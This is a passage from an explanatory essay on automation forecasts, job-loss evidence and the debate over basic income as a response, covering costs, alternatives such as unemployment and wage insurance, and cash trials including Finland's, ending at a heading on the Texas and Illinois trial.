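To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This means that the experts had labelled the occupations consistently, but not necessarily correctly, since the test compared the classifier's predictions with those same labels. Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland, in *Behind the headline number* (2019), considered these subjective labels the study's most serious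 weakness.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their estimates left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and new jobs, and they gave the period only as "perhaps a decade or two". But they also called their probabilities "a rough timeline" and expected computers to replace most workers in transport, office support and production in a first wave. Readers who treated the 47 percent figure as a forecast of job losses went too far, though the paper's wording gave that reading some support.

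### Why a study of tasks found 9 percent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had put the chance of automation at 98 percent for bookkeeping clerks and 92 percent for shop assistants. Yet only 24 percent of the bookkeepers and 4 percent of the shop assistants did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact.

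Arntz and colleagues therefore turned to an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They assigned Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to the American respondents and estimated how these varied with each person's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They used that relationship to predict a new probability for every worker. Only 9 percent of American workers had a probability of 70 percent or more. The average share across 21 countries was also 9 percent, with 6 percent in Korea and 12 percent in Austria.

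The two estimates are closer than they look. Arntz and colleagues reused the same 70 expert labels, and part of the gap comes from the cut-off for high risk. Suppose five workers have a 90 percent risk and five have a 10 percent risk. Half are at high risk, and the average risk is 50 percent. If better data moves the first five to 65 percent and the others to 35 percent, nobody is then at high risk, but the average is still 50 percent. Arntz and colleagues found a shift of this kind, with fewer jobs at either extreme. Hyee, an OECD economist, cites a later estimate, also task-based, that 14 percent of jobs across countries and 10 percent in the United States are at high risk.

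Ten years after their forecast, Frey and Osborne argued in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that counting tasks misleads because engineers redesign the work. Lamplighters disappeared even though nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb lamp posts. This is a fair reply to Arntz and colleagues, but it also makes any such forecast harder, including Frey and Osborne's own, because the forecaster has to guess how someone will reorganise a job.

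### What happened to employment

In November 2026 American unemployment was 4.0 percent, and 59.3 percent of adults had jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That share was up from 58.6 percent in September 2013, as reported in Accelerated Analytics' *U.S. Economy Added 148,000 Jobs in September* (2013), and about 19 million more Americans had jobs than in September 2013. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 63.2 to 61.8 percent over the same period, but the population was also ageing. In the New Statesman's *Is AI-led job displacement about to reshape the economy?* (2023), Aaron Benanav recalled stories of robots that would flip burgers, pick strawberries and sew T-shirts, and wrote that most of the firms behind them failed within months.

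Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations by risk proved more accurate than the popular reading of their total as a forecast of job losses. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, an OECD study by Georgieff and Milanez (2021), followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in all of them, but by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. The link was weaker in the United States, where the think tank ITIF, in *Oops* (2022), found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk and its job losses up to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, who were near the top of the risk list, had grown by 16.4 percent. Coelli and Borland found that Frey and Osborne's probabilities predicted job changes from 2013 to 2018 no better than older measures of how routine an occupation was.

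In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared employment in 2019 and 2024. It fell by an average of 3 percent in occupations at high risk of automation and 6 percent in medium-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. They could match only 70 occupations, which came from lists of the jobs most and least suited to AI assistance, and they gave each the same weight regardless of its size. The number of telemarketers fell by half, while the number of people working as models more than doubled.

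These records are consistent with work shifting between occupations, which can be hard on the people who have to move. The job-loss premise requires the total number of jobs to shrink, and it had not. The forecast's list of safe jobs has held up worst. Frey and Osborne had put writers, journalists and software engineers at low risk, but Broady and colleagues describe how AI systems have since made progress on each of the three kinds of work that were supposed to protect people from automation.

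### The advocates and their plans

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford cited the Oxford study in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) and relied on the purchasing-power argument. Andy Stern, a former president of the service employees' union, reached a similar view of the job market in *Raising the Floor* (2016) and concluded that collective bargaining could not protect people whose jobs had disappeared. The table lists their plans beside those of Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, and the entrepreneur Andrew Yang.

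| Advocate | Payment | Who would receive it | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2015 | $10,000 a year | Working-age adults, with more for those who finish school | Existing poverty programmes and about $1 trillion of new taxes |
| Stern, 2016 | $1,000 a month | Adults aged 18 to 64, and older people with a smaller pension | Existing welfare programmes and new taxes |
| Hughes, 2018 | $500 a month | Adults who work, study or care for relatives, in households below $50,000 | Higher taxes on the richest 1 percent |
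| Yang, 2018–20 | $1,000 a month | Every citizen aged 18 or over | A 10 percent value-added tax and savings on existing benefits |

Only Stern's and Yang's plans come close to a basic income as defined at the start. Ford wanted to reward schooling because he feared that people would stop studying once education no longer led to a job. Hughes proposed a guaranteed income with a broad work requirement and argued for it mainly on the grounds of inequality.

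Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT popularised the idea of a new machine age but rejected basic income. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014) they preferred Milton Friedman's negative income tax, because they thought work gave people purpose as well as money and wanted a scheme that rewarded it. As the village example showed, a negative income tax rewards work no more than a basic income does at the same tax rates. Their practical proposal, a larger tax credit for low earners, does encourage people to take a job, because those who earn nothing don't receive it. They also expected the economy to need human workers for some time, and put schools, infrastructure and new businesses ahead of any income scheme.

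Yang took the automation argument to the largest audience. He ran for the Democratic presidential nomination from late 2017 until February 2020 and called his payment the Freedom Dividend. His campaign warned that new technology could take the jobs of one in three American workers within twelve years, and he said automation had already destroyed four million factory jobs. Economists at Ball State University made a similar estimate, attributing 88 percent of factory job losses between 2000 and 2010 to rising productivity. The economist Susan Houseman replied that much of the measured productivity growth came from computers becoming more powerful, which does not mean that machines replaced the workers who built them. At a debate in October 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the losses mainly on trade policy.

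Paying $12,000 a year to roughly 235 million adult citizens would have cost about $2.8 trillion. Yang expected his value-added tax to raise $800 billion, and he counted on economic growth and lower spending on other programmes for much of the rest. If shops passed the tax on in full, a person would have to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods to pay back the whole $12,000. The tax suited his forecast because it would still raise money when people bought what the machines made, even if the machines' owner lived abroad. But owners who saved their profits would pay little of it.

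Basic income attracted backers in Silicon Valley. *A Brief History of Free Money* (Heimer 2017) lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those considering a minimum income to soften the effects of automation. Zuckerberg gave a different reason at Harvard that year, describing basic income as a cushion that would let people try new things. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced in 2016 that it would fund research on basic income because he expected technology to continue eliminating traditional jobs while creating great wealth. Y Combinator began with a pilot for up to 100 families in Oakland.

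Olli Kangas, an official who helped design Finland's basic income trial, also cited the Oxford study, according to another article in the New Statesman.

### The Swiss vote of 2016

Switzerland held the first national vote on a basic income on 5 June 2016. The proposal would have written into the constitution an unconditional income large enough for everyone to live in dignity and take part in public life, and left parliament to set the amount. The campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. The government estimated the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year. It expected savings on social benefits, together with taxes on earned income, to cover all but 25 billion, and estimated that raising the rest would require an increase of about eight percentage points in value-added tax. Almost 77 percent of voters rejected the proposal.

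The Swiss campaign for basic income used automation as an argument. In the spring of 2016 supporters marched through Zurich dressed as cardboard robots, and argued that machines should take over work so that people could be free to choose their own. Supporters also laid a giant poster on a square in Geneva asking what people would do if their income were taken care of. Nicholson, in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, treats this as the older kind of campaign, from before advocates turned to AI.

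The Swiss campaigners adopted the automation argument late. They had started collecting signatures in April 2012, well over a year before Frey and Osborne's paper, and their poster asked about freedom. A forecast of mass unemployment would also have been hard to sell to voters, since little more than 3 percent of Swiss workers were registered as unemployed. The referendum result is weak evidence about the automation argument, because voters could reject the proposal over its cost or the lack of any duty to work, whatever they thought about robots.

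### Autor and the White House

The economist David Autor responded to the premise that automation would cause job losses in "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?" (2015). Most jobs combine several tasks, and when a machine takes over some of them, the others become more valuable. An excavator, for example, makes its driver far more productive than a labourer with a shovel. Employers may then want more drivers if customers buy more building work as it gets cheaper.

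Autor's best-known example is the bank teller. American banks quadrupled their cash machines to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. The machines cut the number of tellers a branch needed by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40 percent more of them in cities, nearly enough to offset the reduction. The number of tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010, to about 550,000, as the remaining tellers spent more time selling services. Customers then moved to banking by phone, branches closed, and by 2023 there were about 350,000 tellers.

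The example therefore supports the claim that machines raise the demand for labour if some part of the job still needs a person, if sales grow enough as prices fall, and if workers can learn the part that remains. Farming still needed some workers, but food sales did not grow enough as prices fell, because people can eat only so much. Displaced farm workers found jobs elsewhere because richer households bought other things. Autor accepted that machines might one day make human labour unnecessary, and thought the main economic problem would then be how to distribute wealth, which is where the fair-shares version of the automation argument starts.

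President Obama's advisers took a similar position in two 2016 reports, one in October on preparing for AI and one in December on its economic effects. The December report cited estimates that 9 to 47 percent of jobs were at risk. It also used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to calculate that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour were exposed to automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. Yang later quoted the 83 percent figure in support of his dividend, whereas the advisers had recommended education, training and stronger unemployment insurance.

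Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, doubted that workers would simply adjust. He noted that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work had fallen from 98 percent in 1954 to 88 percent. A growing number of people can be without jobs even when total employment is high. But Furman thought that replacing the safety net with a basic income meant giving up on getting these men back into jobs.

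### Displacement, new tasks and robots

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave both sides a common framework in "Automation and New Tasks" (2019). They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share of income (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, which raises output and the demand for workers in the remaining tasks. New tasks in which people have an advantage raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect).

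Total pay equals output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 60 percent, so workers receive 60. If a new machine cuts the share to 54 percent, output has to grow by about 11 percent to keep total pay at 60. If the machine raises output by 15 percent, workers receive 62. If it raises output by only 3 percent, they receive less than 56. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so" technology, and think it harms workers more than the brilliant machines people usually fear. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still replaces the worker, but it creates little wealth to pay for new jobs.

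Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement cut demand for American labour by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, the loss from displacement rose to 0.70 percent a year and the gain from new tasks fell to 0.35 percent. Over those thirty years the difference adds up to a loss of about 10 percent, which rising output had to offset. They infer both effects from changes in labour's share within industries, so the estimates may also reflect other causes of those changes, such as employers' growing power over wages.

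"Robots and Jobs," which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo first circulated in 2017, measured how industrial robots affected employment. It compared areas whose industries, especially car making, had adopted many robots with areas whose industries had not. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults with jobs by about 0.4 percentage points locally. After allowing for the benefit of cheaper goods to the rest of the country, they estimated that it lowered the national share by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42 percent. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers between the early 1990s and 2007, which by their estimate meant about 400,000 fewer jobs.

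The estimated loss is evidence of technological unemployment, because the affected areas did not replace the jobs. It equals about a tenth of the fall in American factory employment over the period. The estimate does not support a number as large as Yang's four million, but it does not refute his figure either, because it covers only industrial robots and he counted every kind of automation in later years. It also does not support a payment to everyone, since the losses were concentrated in places that a government could identify.

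### A basic income in 1979

In a 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, the economist David Henderson imagines that someone in 1979 had foreseen what would happen to American manufacturing and persuaded the government to adopt a basic income. Factory jobs peaked that year at 19.4 million and fell 34 percent over the next forty years, to 12.8 million, while manufacturing output rose 98 percent. Henderson argues that with a basic income, some of the displaced workers would have chosen not to work, and the country would have had less medical care, fewer restaurant meals, fewer repairs and higher taxes. He makes the same argument about 1900, when 11.1 million Americans worked in farming.

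His forecaster is right about every factory job but wrong to expect a shortage of work, because total employment grew by nearly 60 million over those forty years. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent likewise does not establish the job-loss premise, because a list of occupations that machines can do, however accurate, leaves out the jobs that nobody has thought of yet.

Henderson is less convincing on the harm a 1979 basic income would have done. He assumes that "a few million" displaced workers would have stayed out of work for good. In the Seattle and Denver experiments, husbands on a guaranteed income worked only about 7 percent less, and few gave up work altogether. Those payments were temporary, so permanent ones might have had a larger effect. Henderson also leaves out the factory workers who never found another job as good, whom a basic income would have helped.

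He concedes that AI could be different and reduce the number of jobs. He argues that output would then grow so fast that the budget deficit would shrink and a basic income would be easier to afford, so the country can wait until that happens. Waiting avoids acting on a false forecast, but it relies on the government being able to tax the new output and on Congress acting quickly once the jobs have gone. Nixon's much smaller plan spent three years in Congress and failed.

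## Whether basic income suits displaced workers: the dispute since 2015

Even if the forecasts are right and machines push millions of people out of their jobs, advocates of basic income still have to show that a monthly payment to everyone would help those people more than other uses of the money. Many economists who wrote about the idea after 2015 thought it would not, including Daron Acemoglu, whose research had measured the jobs lost to robots.

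### Money for people who have lost nothing

Robert Greenstein, then head of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank that studies aid to the poor, objected to basic income in *Universal Basic Income May Sound Attractive* (2016). Paying every American $10,000 a year would cost more than $3 trillion a year. Greenstein did not believe Congress would raise that much in new taxes, so he expected it to fund any basic income by ending programmes for people on low incomes. He argued that this would spread money meant for the poorest two-fifths across the whole population and increase poverty. He cited the economist Ed Dolan's estimate that ending every means-tested programme outside health care would pay for only $1,582 a person. Brookings' *Money for nothing* called basic income "a reasonable response" to joblessness caused by technology, but sided with Greenstein.

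Hoynes and Rothstein found that, after adjusting for household size, cash and food benefits in 2016 averaged $12,600 a person in elderly households, $8,000 in households with a disabled member, and $2,200 in households with children. Replacing these benefits with one flat payment would take money from the old and the disabled. But households with no children and no elderly or disabled members averaged only $500 a person, and those of them without earnings only about $2,000. Existing benefits therefore give little to someone like a 45-year-old warehouse worker whose children have left home and whose job a robot now does.

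Kearney and Mogstad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, calculated that paying $10,000 to every adult would cost $2.49 trillion. The richest fifth of families would receive $0.48 trillion of that, almost as much as the $0.56 trillion for the poorest fifth. Reducing the payment by 30 cents for each dollar earned above $20,000, or above $40,000 for a married couple, would cut the total to $1.20 trillion. The richest fifth would then receive $0.02 trillion, and the poorest fifth would receive the same amount as before.

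The second scheme is a kind of negative income tax. As in the village example, the $1.29 trillion difference is money that a basic income with matching taxes would pay out and then collect back. Greenstein doubted that Congress would ever pass those taxes.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost just over $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output and a little under half of federal spending. Acemoglu (2019), in *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer*, estimated about $4 trillion because he multiplied $12,000 by the whole population, including children. In 2017, $12,000 almost reached the poverty line for an adult living alone, but by 2024 it covered only three-quarters of it.

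The philosopher Karl Widerquist calls this gross cost "meaningless" and names Acemoglu's article among many that treat it as a real cost. He writes that a government could give every American $10 billion without raising prices, as long as it taxed the money back immediately.

Widerquist's own estimate, in *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017), counts only what people receive beyond what they pay back. It assumes a grant of $12,000 for each adult and $6,000 for each child, with 50 cents withdrawn for each dollar of other income. A single adult with no other income adds $12,000 to the net cost, one with $10,000 adds $7,000, and one at or above the break-even income of $24,000 adds nothing. Most Americans are above their break-even income, so the net cost came to $539 billion, about a sixth of the gross cost of $3.4 trillion.

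Applying the same method to $1,000 a month for adults only gives a net cost of about $210 billion, based on the Census Bureau's 2024 household incomes by bracket. Within each bracket, the net payments of households above their break-even income offset some of the net gains of households below theirs, so calculating household by household would probably give a figure closer to $300 billion. Either figure is less than a tenth of the gross cost.

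These net costs are small largely because the withdrawal rate is high. The 50 percent rate is added to existing taxes, so a single person earning $20,000 would lose about 68 cents of the next dollar, including payroll and federal income tax. That is close to the higher of the two rates in the Seattle and Denver experiments. Widerquist's method also counts Social Security pensions as income, so a pensioner with $20,000 a year adds only $2,000 to the cost.

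Lower tax rates on the poor would make the net cost larger. To raise $3.2 trillion, a flat tax would have to take about a fifth of the income households report to the Census Bureau. A single person would then break even at $60,000, most households would come out ahead, and the net cost might be three times as high. Scott Santens, a basic income advocate, put the net cost at about $900 billion for a plan paying $12,000 to each adult citizen and $4,000 to each child, in the World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017).

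Some critics accept the arithmetic but object when advocates present only the net cost. Econlib's *The hardest problem in public policy* accepts that a basic income can match a payment made only to the poor, but argues that the honest way to state the tax cost is to assume that everyone gets the money. The government would have to collect all of that tax, and Greenstein estimated that taxing a $3.28 trillion basic income under the existing income tax would recover only between a sixth and a quarter of it. The net cost also leaves out the tax rate on the next dollar earned, which is what discourages work.

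Net cost is a particularly poor guide in a debate about automation, because it is low only while most adults have jobs. About 163 million Americans are employed. If a tenth of them lost their jobs and had no other income, the net cost of paying $1,000 a month would rise by nearly $200 billion a year. If hardly anyone had other income, net cost would be almost as high as gross cost.

### How much of a lost wage it replaces

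A worker who earned $60,000, spent six months without a job and then found one that paid $45,000 would earn $22,500 in the first year, $37,500 less than before. The 25 percent pay cut is realistic. In "Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers" (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that long-serving employees who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania lost about 25 percent of their yearly earnings over the long run.

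The worker was already receiving the $12,000 basic income before the layoff, so the only help with that loss comes from a lower tax bill. With a flat tax of 20 percent, the bill falls from $12,000 to $4,500, which makes up $7,500 of the loss. In each later year the scheme makes up $3,000 of the missing $15,000. Both amounts are a fifth of the loss, matching the tax rate. Under Widerquist's cheaper design, in which the 50 percent tax stops at the break-even income, the worker gains $750 in the first year and nothing afterwards. That design relieves poverty at low cost because it gives so little to people who lose middle incomes.

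Unemployment insurance replaces about half of a worker's pay in most states, up to a cap, usually for no more than 26 weeks. This worker would receive $15,000 where the cap allows it, twice what the basic income adds in the first year. But the benefit then stops while the basic income continues, so someone who never found another job would have received more from the basic income after fifteen months. Which payment suits displaced workers better depends heavily on how long they stay out of work.

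### Wages, work and the diagnosis

Kearney and Mogstad argued that basic income was poorly suited to the problems of the American labour market. Men without a college degree working full time earned roughly 10 to 18 percent less in 2018 than in 1980, after inflation. The share of men aged 25 to 34 with only a high-school education who had jobs fell by more than nine percentage points between 1999 and 2015. Technology contributed to these trends, along with trade, weaker unions and outsourcing. Kearney and Mogstad thought that unconditional cash would not address these causes and would further reduce employment. In one study they cite, lottery winners earned about $11 less from work for each $100 of prize money.

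They preferred wage subsidies such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, along with spending on skills and limited cash for people who could not work or were temporarily out of a job. Wage subsidies suit a labour market with too many bad jobs, but not one with too few jobs, because they pay nothing to someone no employer will hire. They also don't address the causes, since they leave unions and technology unchanged. Hoynes and Rothstein also argue, as Robert Theobald did in the 1960s, that a payment's effect on work matters much less if machines really are eliminating jobs.

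Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson made a different objection in *Power and Progress* (2023). In a passage quoted in the economist Michael Roberts's review, they wrote that people who work report better psychological well-being than people who only receive transfers, and will give up considerable sums to keep working. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues found support for this in an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, in which some refugees received cash and others earned a similar amount for simple tasks. The workers' well-being improved much more, and about two-thirds of them were willing to continue for a time without pay. However, people in a refugee camp have little else to do, so the difference might be smaller elsewhere.

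Van Parijs, quoted in Kenworthy's *Universal basic income*, answers that a basic income makes it easier to take a break between jobs, train, shorten one's hours or become self-employed. He rejects keeping everyone busy for its own sake as "work fetishism". Some of the harm of unemployment may come from the shame attached to it. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although little else about their circumstances had changed. The value of work is a good reason to create jobs, but it doesn't justify refusing an income to people who have no job available to them.

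### Who decides what machines do

Acemoglu objected to basic income mainly on political grounds. He compared it to the "bread and circuses" of ancient Rome, which kept discontented people quiet without giving them opportunities or influence. In *Is Universal Basic Income a good idea?* (Varoufakis 2021), a debate with the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, Acemoglu argues that automation has caused a shortage of good jobs but that there is little sign of joblessness. He wanted to redirect technology away from replacing workers, reduce large companies' control over it, and strengthen workers' bargaining power. He wrote that a basic income does none of these things, and that adopting one means accepting a society divided between a productive minority and everyone else. In his 2019 article he had conceded that a basic income would be better than mass impoverishment.

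Varoufakis also opposed a basic income funded by ordinary taxation and proposed a "universal basic dividend" instead. Companies would deposit perhaps 10 percent of their shares in a public fund, which would pay the dividends to every resident, and the central bank would add newly created money. He wanted this in addition to public services and a job guarantee. He warned that a job guarantee could become a "latter-day Victorian workhouse" unless people had a small income of their own that let them turn down bad jobs.

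The dividend alone would not let anyone do that. If American listed companies are worth about $70 trillion and pay out around 1.2 percent of that each year, a tenth of their shares would yield about $84 billion a year, or roughly $310 per adult. Other shareholders would still own nine-tenths of each company and decide what it built. Acemoglu answered that a government could tax profits and spend the revenue on whatever worked best, without tying it to a universal payment. He also saw no evidence that basic income would raise wages.

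There is some evidence that cash strengthens workers' position. The historian Anton Jäger, a critic of basic income, told Steinmetz-Jenkins in *Why These Leftists Oppose Free Money* that the American pandemic cheques had made this clear, although he doubted that they helped workers to organise. But employers were short of staff for much of that period. Being able to refuse a job helps workers much less if the employer can buy a machine instead.

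Other critics thought Acemoglu and Johnson had not gone far enough. Roberts objected that taxes, regulation and stronger unions would leave the same people in control of technology, and called for common ownership. The economist David Spencer argued in 2024 that society should use AI to lighten work and shorten hours, and that Acemoglu and Johnson's case for more democracy supported this.

### The alternatives compared

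The table applies six remedies to the worker in the earlier example, who earned $60,000, spent six months without a job and then found one at $45,000. It assumes that the job guarantee pays $15 an hour and that wage insurance pays half the gap between the old wage and the new one.

| Remedy | Recipients | When the money arrives | First-year gain for this worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income with a flat tax | Every adult | Monthly, from before the layoff | $7,500, then $3,000 a year |
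| Unemployment insurance | Laid-off employees with enough past earnings | Within weeks, if the system works | Up to $15,000, then nothing |
| Wage insurance | Displaced workers who take a lower-paid job | After the new job starts | $3,750, then $7,500 a year until it ends |
| Wage subsidy (Earned Income Tax Credit) | Low earners, mainly parents | After the yearly tax return | Nothing without children |
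| Job guarantee | Anyone who accepts a public job | Once the government has created the job | $15,600 in wages |
| Retraining | People who enrol | After the course, if it leads to a job | Usually no cash |

Unemployment insurance works well for the first six months of unemployment. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends rebuilding it because nobody knows whose jobs AI will take. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have been a mistake, but unemployment insurance pays whatever the cause of the layoff. However, the system was overwhelmed during the pandemic, and Greenstein noted that fewer than 30 percent of jobless Americans received benefits. Florida has long capped payments at $275 a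 week and may pay them for as little as 12 weeks.

The article does not say how large the rebuilt benefits should be or how long they should last. One reader replied that unemployment insurance would fail if AI could do every job. Benefits last about half a year, recipients have to keep applying for jobs that may no longer exist, and graduates who never found a first job get nothing. The reader wrote that if the government removed each of these limits, it would have "reinvented UBI".

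A government could also remove only some of them. A plan that Senator Ron Wyden and others have promoted since the pandemic would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, replace more of a worker's pay, and create a federal allowance of $250 a week for jobseekers who do not qualify for ordinary benefits, including new entrants. The allowance comes to about $1,083 a month, slightly more than the basic income in the table, but only people looking for work would receive it. It would solve the graduate's problem as long as there were some jobs to apply for.

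Wage insurance replaces part of the pay that workers lose when their new job pays less than their old one, a loss unemployment insurance does not cover. The United States offered it to workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that workers just old enough to qualify were more likely to be back in work soon after losing their jobs than those just too young. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Officials had to certify that trade had caused each layoff. Proving that AI had caused a layoff would be even harder, so a new version would probably have to cover every displaced worker.

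Retraining has a mixed record. A national evaluation of federally funded training for adults and displaced workers found no increase in earnings after 30 months. Programmes that screen applicants and prepare them for particular industries have done better. Neither a job guarantee nor retraining can help much if machines also take over the new jobs, though a government can keep people in public jobs that machines could do more cheaply.

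In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, the columnist Matt Bruenig (2026) wants to extend the welfare state rather than replace it with a single payment. Most Americans have no job at any given moment, because they are children, retired or caring for someone, and existing programmes already support them, however imperfectly. Bruenig argues that more productive machines make such programmes easier to afford.

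Advocates' own evidence also gives some support to payments timed to need. In *Right on Time* (2026), the Economic Security Project, which supports guaranteed income, draws on more than 250 American guaranteed-income pilots and concludes that cash has its largest and most consistent effects during transitions, such as a birth or a serious illness. Losing a job is a transition of the same kind.

### A substitute for public services?

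In *Welfare for Markets* (2023), Jäger and Daniel Zamora Vargas argue that support for cash from writers as different as Milton Friedman and Martin Luther King Jr. reflected a retreat from the older aim of taking some goods, such as health care, housing and schooling, out of the market. Jäger links the change partly to deindustrialisation. Black workers replaced by machines on southern farms moved north to factories that were already cutting jobs, so a guaranteed income began to look like the realistic answer.

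Jäger and Zamora Vargas prefer public services and job guarantees. Jäger also doubts that a full basic income will arrive soon, because any affordable scheme would pay too little. In his view, employers still need workers and have no interest in making it easy to refuse a job. This argument depends on automation not having happened. If it did happen, employers would have less reason to resist the payment, and workers would have less power to demand it.

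*The Limits of Basic Income*, a mostly admiring review in American Affairs, agrees that cash alone does not change how an economy works, but qualifies the history. The reviewer sees more continuity with earlier proposals, such as grants of land, which became impractical once most people worked for wages and bought what they needed. The reviewer also considers the post-war welfare state a flawed model to return to, because it assumed a male breadwinner and its early programmes excluded many non-white people.

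The book's contrast between cash and services is less clear for someone who has just lost a salary, because that person needs to pay for housing and food, which most people buy in markets even in countries with generous public services. But an American whose health insurance came with the job might benefit more from a public health service than from $1,000 a month. In Project Syndicate's *Why UBI?*, the economist Lena Lavinas argues that a basic income needs public provision of essentials alongside it.

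### Benanav: weak growth instead of fast machines

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the historian Aaron Benanav argues that advocates of basic income are right about the shortage of decent jobs but wrong to blame machines. The Automation Commission's arithmetic shows how jobs can disappear even when productivity growth slows. If an industry's output growth falls from 5 to 1 percent a year and its productivity growth from 3 to 2 percent, employment goes from growing by 2 percent a year to shrinking by 1 percent.

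Benanav thinks something like this has happened since the 1970s. Too many countries built factories to supply the same world markets, growth slowed, and no other sector has driven growth as manufacturing had. The result has been mainly underemployment rather than mass unemployment, with people settling for insecure, badly paid work. He doubts that a basic income would fix this, because the owners of capital would still control investment and could withhold it if taxes cut into their profits. He would rather put production under democratic control and share out the necessary work.

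Benanav's explanation draws on the historian Robert Brenner's theory of overcapacity, which other Marxists have disputed since the 1990s, and it relies heavily on manufacturing, which now employs fewer than one in ten American workers. Slow productivity growth is also weaker evidence against automation than he suggests. The technologies that Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" replace workers while adding little to output, so they can destroy jobs without causing a productivity boom.

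Even if Benanav is right about the cause, the underemployment he describes gives basic income an advantage over some alternatives. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance depend on a clear break, when a worker loses one job and looks for another. Someone whose hours change every week or who works a series of short contracts may never have such a break. A monthly payment would reach that person without anyone having to decide whether they had been displaced.

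## Cash trials and opinion surveys, 2017 to 2026

The dispute over cash for displaced workers relied mostly on theory, the experiments of the 1970s and studies of other benefits. From 2017 governments, charities and technology companies also paid unconditional cash to tens of thousands of people, and some of these funders were thinking about automation. Finland's government wanted social security to fit changes in working life. Sam Altman's belief that AI might make a basic income necessary led to a trial in Texas and Illinois, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

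Three trials come up most often in the debate. All of them chose the recipients at random from a larger pool.

| Trial | Recipients | Comparison group | Payment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2,000 people on minimum unemployment benefit | Others on the same benefit | €560 a month, replacing the benefit | 2017 to 2018 |
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | $1,000 a month | November 2020 to October 2023 |
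| Germany | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone | 1,580 people | €1,200 a month | 2021 to 2024 |

### Finland: unemployed people

The recipients in the Finnish trial were the most like the people the automation argument is about, since all of them were drawing unemployment benefit when officials picked them. The €560 payment was roughly equal to that benefit after tax, so they got no more money while they were out of work. But they no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the whole payment if they found one. A person in the comparison group who took a job at €2,000 a month lost on average 65.5 percent of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits, and gained about €690. A recipient lost 42.5 percent and gained about €1,150.

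Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, found that recipients in Finland's basic income experiment worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group in the first year, against an average of 49 days. The difference could easily have been due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more. But the government had tightened the conditions for unemployment benefit in January of that year, and the new rules affected the two groups differently, so it is not known how much of the gain came from the basic income.

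Recipients kept using the employment services after attendance became optional. Verho and colleagues attribute this mainly to the supplements that job programmes paid. They suspect that the stronger incentive to work had little effect because many recipients lacked skills. A third had only a basic education, and long-term unemployment was common.

The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) reports that recipients felt less mental strain, sadness and loneliness than the comparison group, and had more trust in other people and in institutions. These findings come from a telephone survey near the end of the trial, which 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered. If contented recipients were more willing to respond, the survey would overstate the benefit.

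The trial also left out many of the workers whom automation would displace. It selected participants only from people who received the flat minimum unemployment benefit from the state. Finns who have recently worked and belong to an unemployment fund instead get a benefit tied to their old wage, and that benefit averaged €1,371 a month in 2017. A paper-mill worker who belonged to a fund and was laid off after twenty years would not have been in the trial, and its €560 a month would have been much less than his benefit.

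### Texas and Illinois: a larger sum for people on low incomes

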